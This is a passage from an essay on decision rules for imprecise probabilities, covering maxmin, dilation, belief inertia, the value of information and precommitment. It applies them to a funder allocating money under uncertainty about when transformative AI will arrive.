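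The two funders started with the same beliefs and saw the same evidence, but the only probability they still share is 0.5. They can lose even that if 2031 brings a third option, worth 5.2 whenever AI arrives after that. The option doesn't change either plan, but to keep their plans, the funder with the project must now give the middle period a probability of at most 0.48, and the funder without it must give at least 0.52. This method gives up consequentialism, because the funders disagree as a result of one having owned a project that no longer matters.

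Siniscalchi, who defends reversals, finds this harder to accept than Hanany and Klibanoff do. In his example, an urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. A player learns that the ball drawn is not yellow and then bets on black or red. The rule leaves the player with a single distribution, and so no ambiguity, if a yellow ball would have paid 1, but with the whole set of distributions if it would have paid nothing. He points out that people normally think ambiguity depends on how much information one has, and the player has the same information in both cases.

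The method is also somewhat circular, because the funder has to work out the best plan first and then choose beliefs that agree with it. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein say, this gives no advice beyond making a plan and sticking to it. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that make the calculation practical, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extends the approach to the smooth rule, but in both the funder still has to find the plan before choosing the beliefs. The consistency is also limited, because Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain among the best. They prove that no rule of this type for maxmin can also preserve the ranking of all the rejected plans.

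### Foreseeing the reversal or overriding it

The funder can instead accept that they will want to switch and plan for it. Economists call this sophisticated choice, and Siniscalchi favours it. The funder reasons backwards from 2031, when they know they will choose the programme. Leaving the decision until then is therefore worth 4 to them, not 7, so they refuse to pay 0.1 to keep the choice open.

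A funder who foresees the reversal may also support a different cause today. Suppose the funder could spend the money now on near-term aid worth 5 whatever the arrival date. Together with the early project, that is worth at least 10 × 0.1 + 5 = 6. A funder who trusts the plan saves the money, because the endowment plan is worth 7. A sophisticated funder spends it on aid, because 6 is better than the 4 they expect from waiting. In general, the sophisticated funder gives to aid now if it is worth more than 3, while the funder who trusts the plan does so only if it is worth more than 6. A foundation that can't rely on its future board therefore has a reason to spend early that doesn't depend on when AI will arrive.

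Resolute choice means keeping to the plan without adjusting beliefs to fit it. In 2031 the resolute funder updates prior by prior, sees that maxmin now favours the programme, and still chooses the endowment because they had planned to. They therefore keep the full 7. Hanany and Klibanoff credit Edward McClennen and Mark Machina with the idea that people can be consistent by letting earlier choices influence later ones.

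It is hard to give the funder of 2031 a reason to keep to the endowment. They chose it because it balanced the early project, and that project is over. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine asking such a person why an outcome that is now impossible should still affect them. The resolute funder can answer that the guarantee of 7 was available only to someone who would go through with the endowment, and that a policy of switching is worth 4. I think that is a good reason to want to be a resolute funder, but a weaker reason to act like one in 2031, when the guarantee has already had whatever effect it will have. Someone who agrees will want a firmer way to keep to the plan than resolve.

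### What commitment is worth

Being committed to the endowment is worth 7 at the start, while being free to choose in 2031 is worth 4 once the funder foresees the reversal. They would therefore give up as much as 3 in every outcome to be bound, which is a large part of the value at stake, but a much smaller penalty could bind them. In 2031 the programme is ahead by only 0.83, so an agreement with a penalty of 0.84 for withdrawing would be enough to keep them to the endowment, and they would never incur the penalty.

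The funder could bind itself with a multi-year grant, signing an agreement now to pay the endowment's managers in 2031 if transformative AI has not arrived. If it broke the agreement, it would have to pay legal fees and would lose the trust of other grantees. A restricted endowment is a stronger commitment because the funder hands over the money at the start, under terms that allow the trustees to spend it only on work after 2040, and a later board can't get it back. Both would also protect the funder against an ordinary loss of interest in the distant future, which may be a bigger risk for most foundations than maxmin is.

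These figures assume that all the money must go to one option. If the funder can divide it in 2031, the maxmin choice is an even split, which is worth 5 whether AI arrives in the 2030s or later. Judged from the start, a plan that gives the programme a share *y* is worth at least 7 − 3*y*, so the even split is worth 5.5. Commitment is then worth only 1.5. However, a fixed penalty for departing from the plan would have to be larger than before, because in 2031 the split is better than the endowment by 2.5.

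A commitment can also stop the funder from responding to real evidence. Suppose there is a probability *q* that research will show by 2031 exactly which period AI will arrive in, if it hasn't arrived already, and that *q* is the same whatever the arrival date. A funder who is free to choose then gets 10 if the research succeeds and at least 4 on average if it doesn't, which is at least 4 + 6*q* overall. A funder who is locked into the endowment gets 7, so freedom is better if *q* is above one half. An endowment with a release clause, which lets the trustees redirect the money only if specified evidence appears, is better than either, at 7 + 3*q*. The clause has to exclude the fact that AI has not arrived by 2030, or it will release the money in the very case where the funder wanted to be bound.

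The figure of 3 is also based on a maxmin funder's valuation at the start, which other people need not share. If the right value of *e* was 0.1, binding the funder to the endowment gains 3. If it was 0.6, the programme would have been worth 9 in advance and the endowment 7, so the commitment loses 2. A funder who is confident in maxmin should be willing to pay for the restriction. One who adopted the rule with some doubts has less reason to restrict a board that will know more about AI than the funder does.

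## Can news about AI progress widen the set or fail to move it?

A release clause in an endowment is only useful if the evidence that triggers it helps the trustees decide. A funder with a precise distribution can rely on this because free evidence never lowers the expected value of their decisions, but a funder with a credal set can't. Some news would widen their range of probabilities whichever way it turned out, and some sets are so inclusive that no news would narrow them.

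### A report that spreads the probabilities

Suppose a funder gives early arrival, by the end of 2035, a probability of exactly 0.5. A research group is about to report the output of a model, which will be either "early" or "late". The output is right if a certain assumption about AI research is true, and wrong if the assumption is false. The funder gives the assumption a probability *q*, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and considers it independent of the arrival date. (All these figures are stipulated.)

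An output of "early" therefore means that early arrival and the assumption are both true or both false. An output of "late" means that one is true and the other false. Under every distribution in the set, the probability of the output "early" is 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5. Conditioning each distribution on the output gives

p(early arrival | output "early") = 0.5*q* / 0.5 = *q*

p(early arrival | output "late") = 0.5(1 − *q*) / 0.5 = 1 − *q*

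Both *q* and 1 − *q* run from 0.2 to 0.8, so whatever the report contains, the funder goes from a probability of exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision because it happens whatever the evidence is.

Now suppose the funder must choose between a grant worth 10 if arrival is early and nothing if it is late, and a safe alternative worth 4. Before the report, the grant's expected value is 5, so the funder chooses the grant. After either output, its expected value is between 2 and 8, so a maxmin funder takes the safe 4. A funder who foresees this will pay up to 1 not to read the report.

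Dividing the money doesn't help here, because the safe alternative gains nothing when the grant does badly. The report can do harm even when a better hedge is available. In the two-programme example, preparedness is worth 6 per unit at a probability of 0.5. After the report, the range includes the switching point of 0.375, so the maxmin funder splits the budget evenly and gets 5 per unit.

Less cautious rules can avoid the loss. Under alpha-maxmin, the grant is worth 8 − 6*α* after either output, so a funder with *α* below 2/3 still chooses it. Under the smooth rule, with equal weights on *q* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8 and a logarithmic *φ*, the grant is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed 4, which is what the safe alternative gives. A funder more averse to ambiguity would switch to the safe alternative under this rule.

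### Why free evidence never harms a precise funder

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility with a precise distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, set out the proof. Let V(*j* | *k*) be the expected value of option *j* after result *k*. Someone who doesn't look must choose one option for all results, while someone who looks can choose the best option for each. Good's theorem is that

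Σ p(*k*) · max V(*j* | *k*) ≥ max Σ p(*k*) · V(*j* | *k*)

Each maximum is over the options *j*, and each sum is over the results *k*. The left side is the value of looking and the right side is the value of not looking. The inequality holds because the best option for each result is at least as good, given that result, as any option chosen in advance.

For a funder with the precise probability *q* = 0.8, the numbers are as follows:

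| | Output "early" | Output "late" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe alternative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better of the two | 8 | 4 | 6 |

This funder gains 1 by reading the report. At *q* = 0.5 the model is no better than a coin toss, so the funder neither gains nor loses by reading. The theorem is about expectations, so a particular result can still be disappointing. If the output is "late", the funder with *q* = 0.8 is left with 4, down from the 5 they expected before reading.

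The evidence must also be free in the strict sense that learning it does not change what the options are worth. Bradley and Steele give an example of evidence that is not free, which is hearing who the murderer is before reading a detective novel. A public forecast that drew more investment into AI would not be free either, since it could change what the funder's grants would achieve.

### Which rules break the theorem

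Every distribution in the funder's set satisfies Good's theorem, yet the maxmin funder would pay not to read the report. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee whose members each have a precise distribution. Each member would want to read the report if they alone chose afterwards. But they know that the committee will use maxmin and take the safe 4 whatever the output, so they all prefer not to read it.

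Maximality, by contrast, forbids an option only if another is better under every distribution. After either output it permits both the grant and the safe alternative, so members cannot predict what the committee will do. For the member with *q* = 0.8, reading could have an expected value of 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on what the committee would choose after each output. Paying 0.1 not to read is worth 4.9, which is more than 3 and 4 but less than 5 and 6, so maximality permits both reading the report and paying to avoid it.

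Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires a funder to avoid free evidence. After each result, the rule permits the option with the highest expected value under any given probability function in the set. By Good's theorem, looking at the evidence and then choosing that option has at least as high an expected value under that function as not looking. The same holds for E-admissibility.

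They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. Rules like maxmin, which rank all options but violate the independence condition of expected utility, can require people to avoid evidence. They therefore accept rules that sometimes permit avoiding evidence, but not rules that ever require it.

This is a modest protection. A foundation that pays 0.1 to avoid the report and then buys the grant could have read the report for free, bought the grant anyway and been 0.1 better off whenever AI arrived. Bradley and Steele treat the later choice as outside the person's present control, which may be realistic for an individual. A foundation can often sign the grant agreement before opening the report, so paying to avoid the report is harder for it to justify.

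### Has the funder lost knowledge?

James Joyce defends dilation as the right response to evidence of this kind. An example with 1,000 similar cases, 500 of which have early arrival, helps show why. The model outputs "early" in about half of the cases, and a share *q* of that half have early arrival. The funder doesn't know *q*, so keeping a probability of 0.5 after seeing the output would amount to claiming, without evidence, that the model is exactly as good as a coin toss.

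Critics reply with a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White. Someone who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. If the coin is tossed and lands with the claim showing, it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. An observer who had no idea whether the claim was true must then, it seems, become just as uncertain whether the coin landed heads, even though they know the coin is fair.

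Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs here if we also accept Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Roughly, the principle requires a person's present beliefs to agree with those they expect to have later. The funder knows that their range tomorrow will be 0.2 to 0.8, so Reflection seems to require that range today, yet today they have good reason to assign a probability of 0.5. Topey concludes that defenders of sets of probabilities must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

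One reply is that the two ranges have the same ends but represent different beliefs. The distribution with *q* = 0.8 gives early arrival a probability of 0.8 after the output "early" and 0.2 after "late". The funder therefore knows the ends of tomorrow's range but not which set of distributions they will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that such ranges leave out information that matters for dilation. The reply answers Topey if Reflection applies only to whole sets of distributions, but not if it also applies to the range for a single event.

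The defence works better for the funder's beliefs than for the maxmin rule. The maxmin funder rejects the grant after "early" because the model may be bad (*q* = 0.2), and after "late" because it may be good (*q* = 0.8). Each fear is reasonable alone, but no single value of *q* justifies both. Always making the grant is worth 5 under every distribution, and always rejecting it is worth 4. So the funder can accept that their probability has become imprecise without concluding that they should reject the grant.

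Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding or reducing dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding sets in which it occurs. In their work on free evidence, they say that dilation is not a good reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating. Excluding sets is easier to justify when the funder knows something about the source. If the model's record puts *q* between 0.6 and 0.8, an output of "early" raises the range to 0.6–0.8, and "late" lowers it to 0.2–0.4. The maxmin funder then buys the grant only after "early". The funder's expected value is 5*q* + 2, which is at least 5, so they have no reason to avoid the report.

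Dilation is therefore mainly a danger when the funder cannot tell whether a source of AI news is better or worse than chance. A company's announcement about a secret system might be such a source, if the company had reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal its progress. The funder would not have this problem with a test whose relation to later progress is known.

### Why seventy years may teach nothing

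Evidence can also leave a set unchanged. Seventy years have passed since the 1956 conference that launched AI as a field, and transformative AI has not arrived. It seems this should at least rule out a 90% chance of arrival next year for someone with no other evidence. Whether this evidence rules it out depends on which distributions were in the set at the start.

Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of arrival. Statisticians often describe opinions about such a chance with beta distributions, each of which has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. These act like imaginary earlier evidence of *a* years with an arrival and *b* years without one. The starting chance for any year is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *n* years without arrival the chance for the next year is

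*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

With *a* = *b* = 1, the chance after 70 years is 1/72, or about 1.4%. With *a* = 639 and *b* = 1, it starts at 99.8% and is still 639/710, or 90%, after 70 years. If a funder's set contains every beta distribution, it has a member that gives each chance between 0 and 1, both before and after the 70 years, so the range stays at 0 to 1. Each member's chance falls towards 0 as the years pass, but the set always includes members whose *a* + *b* is so large that their chance has hardly fallen.

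Philosophers call this belief inertia. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder uses it as an objection to Joyce's view that a person should hold every distribution compatible with the evidence. Joyce accepts inertia in cases of complete ignorance. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also knows nothing about how the results of tosses should change their opinion.

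As a remedy for people who don't share his view, Joyce also suggested excluding distributions that start too close to 0 or 1 or that rule out some chances altogether. Vallinder proves that this fails. Suppose the funder excludes every distribution whose starting chance is 50% or more. One with *a* = 148 and *b* = 152 starts at 49%, so it remains, and after 70 years it still gives 148/370, or 40%. Distributions with larger *a* and *b* can stay as close to 50% as one likes.

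To make learning possible, the funder has to limit *a* + *b*, the amount of imaginary evidence, because the larger this sum is, the less real evidence moves a distribution. Vallinder thinks that limiting the ratio of *a* to *b* would be enough, but that ratio only fixes the starting chance. If *a* can be at most *m* times *b*, the starting chance can be at most *m*/(*m* + 1), but the set still includes distributions below that limit that real evidence barely moves.

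The funder could instead drop distributions that gave too low a probability to what happened. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, applied once to the whole 70 years, this removes every beta distribution that now gives next year more than about a 9.4% chance. But the result depends on how often the funder checks. If the funder applies the same test at the end of each year, the distribution with *a* = 639 and *b* = 1 passes all 70 tests, because it gave the first year without arrival a probability of 1/640 and each later one a higher probability. Vallinder adds that the order of the evidence can also matter, and that such a rule can leave the set empty.

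Vallinder argues more broadly that Joyce's approach makes nearly every belief inert, except those that the evidence proves or refutes. Any restriction that makes learning possible goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's complaint against precise probabilities. Vallinder finds it more promising to admit that the choice of starting set is largely subjective, or to give the distributions weights that change with the evidence. The argument is a strong objection to the claim that evidence alone determines a credal set, but it is much weaker against a funder who admits that building a set takes judgement, as choosing the weights on forecasters did.

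### A set that can learn

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set in the 1990s that avoids inertia, called the imprecise Dirichlet model. It fixes *a* + *b* at a number *s* but allows any division between *a* and *b*. The range for next year's chance is 0 to 1 before any evidence, and after *n* years without arrival it is

0 to *s* / (*s* + *n*)

With *s* = 2 and 70 years, the upper end is 2/72, or about 2.8%, so the funder has learned something despite starting from complete ignorance. The upper probability of arrival in the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is 1 − (70 × 71)/(79 × 80), or about 0.21. With that upper probability, the long-horizon programme in the two-programme example would be better under every distribution.

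| *s* | Highest chance for 2027 | Highest chance by the end of 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.68 |

Walley favoured values of 1 or 2, but nothing in the history of AI determines *s*. With *s* = 4, the range just reaches the switching point of 0.375, and the funder no longer has a clear answer. The starting year also matters. With *s* = 2, counting only the ten years since the end of 2016 raises the upper probability for 2035 from 0.21 to 0.71.

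A more serious fault is that the model uses no evidence about what AI can do. It treats 1966 and 2026 as equally informative, although AI systems were far more capable in 2026. The only news it can use is that another year has passed without arrival, which always lowers the range. A funder would be wrong to take 0.21 as a serious upper limit. The limit on *s* is useful, though, because it shows how to exclude stubborn distributions without settling on just one distribution.

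### The revision of April 2026

In April 2026, news about AI capabilities helped move Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI able to take over the coding at a leading AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project had used new measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and had also changed an assumption.

If the delay between an automated coder and transformative AI stays the same, the news also brings transformative AI forward by about 18 months. The funder with probabilities from 0.2 to 0.7 can apply this shift by also assuming that each distribution gives arrival a constant yearly chance from April 2026. The probability of arrival by the end of 2035 then becomes the old probability of arrival by mid-2037.

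| Probability of early arrival | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower end of the set | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| A precise funder just below the switching point | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Upper end of the set | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The precise funder moves the whole budget from the long-horizon programme to preparedness. The funder with a set still has the switching point inside their range, so a maxmin funder who can divide the money keeps the even split. The news would have to bring forward the dates in the distribution at the lower end of the range by nearly 11 years to raise that end to 0.375.

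That calculation treats the whole revision as evidence, but part of it was a changed assumption. The funder should condition every distribution only on the measurements. If the set already contained distributions based on both the old and the new assumption, a forecaster's change of mind is no reason to remove the old ones without an argument against them. If the set had left out the new assumption, the funder might need to add distributions based on it, and the set would grow without any new data about AI.

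Members of the set may also differ in how strongly the measurements support early arrival. Longer tasks could be strong evidence under some members and weak evidence under others, depending on how likely success on such tests is to carry over to ordinary work. Suppose the results are between 1 and 3 times as likely if arrival is early as if it is late, and any value in that range can go with any starting probability. The lower end stays at 0.2, because the set includes a member that starts there and for which the results are equally likely either way. The upper end rises from 0.7 to 0.875. The range widens even though the news isn't evidence for late arrival under any member.

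If the set always includes a distribution under which such results are irrelevant, no number of them will raise the lower end. This is belief inertia again, which a limit on scepticism removes. If each result is at least 1.2 times as likely under early arrival, even on the most sceptical distribution, four independent results raise the lower end to 0.34 and five raise it to 0.38. By then the upper end could be close to 1, so the range would be wider than at the start. Yet the funder would have a clear answer, because every distribution would favour preparedness. In practice the funder would need more than five results, since repeated measurements with the same tests are not independent.

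### What forecasting is worth paying for

The EA Forum's *Value of information* page says, as Lewis does, that information is usually worth more when a person's probabilities are less resilient. This doesn't hold for every credal set. A funder with an inert range of 0 to 1 knows as little as possible, but another year of the same evidence would not change their decision.

A shorter range isn't valuable in itself either. A study that narrowed the two-programme funder's range from 0.2–0.7 to 0.3–0.5 would be worth nothing under maxmin, because the switching point would still lie inside the range. Another study might narrow the range to either 0.2–0.35 or 0.45–0.7. One programme would then be better throughout the range, and funding it alone would guarantee 5.2 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, compared with 5 from the even split. The funder should be willing to spend up to just under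 4% of the budget on that study, since the rest would still guarantee more than 5 per unit of the original budget.

Regular updates to median dates are therefore most useful to funders who are close to a switching point. A funder with a wide range should pay more for research into why the fast and slow forecasts differ. For the April measurements, this could mean checking whether AI systems that complete longer test tasks also do more of the work in real companies. If so, the funder would have a reason to drop the most sceptical distributions, and if not, later test results would deserve less weight.

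The model that outputs "early" or "late" shows how much such a check could be worth. Reading the output alone reduced the maxmin funder's value from 5 to 4. If the funder also learned whether the assumption was true, they would know whether arrival would be early. They could then choose the grant, worth 10, in one case and the safe option, worth 4, in the other. Since early arrival had a probability of exactly 0.5, having both the output and the check would give the funder an expected value of 7, up from 5 with neither, so they should pay up to 2 for the pair.
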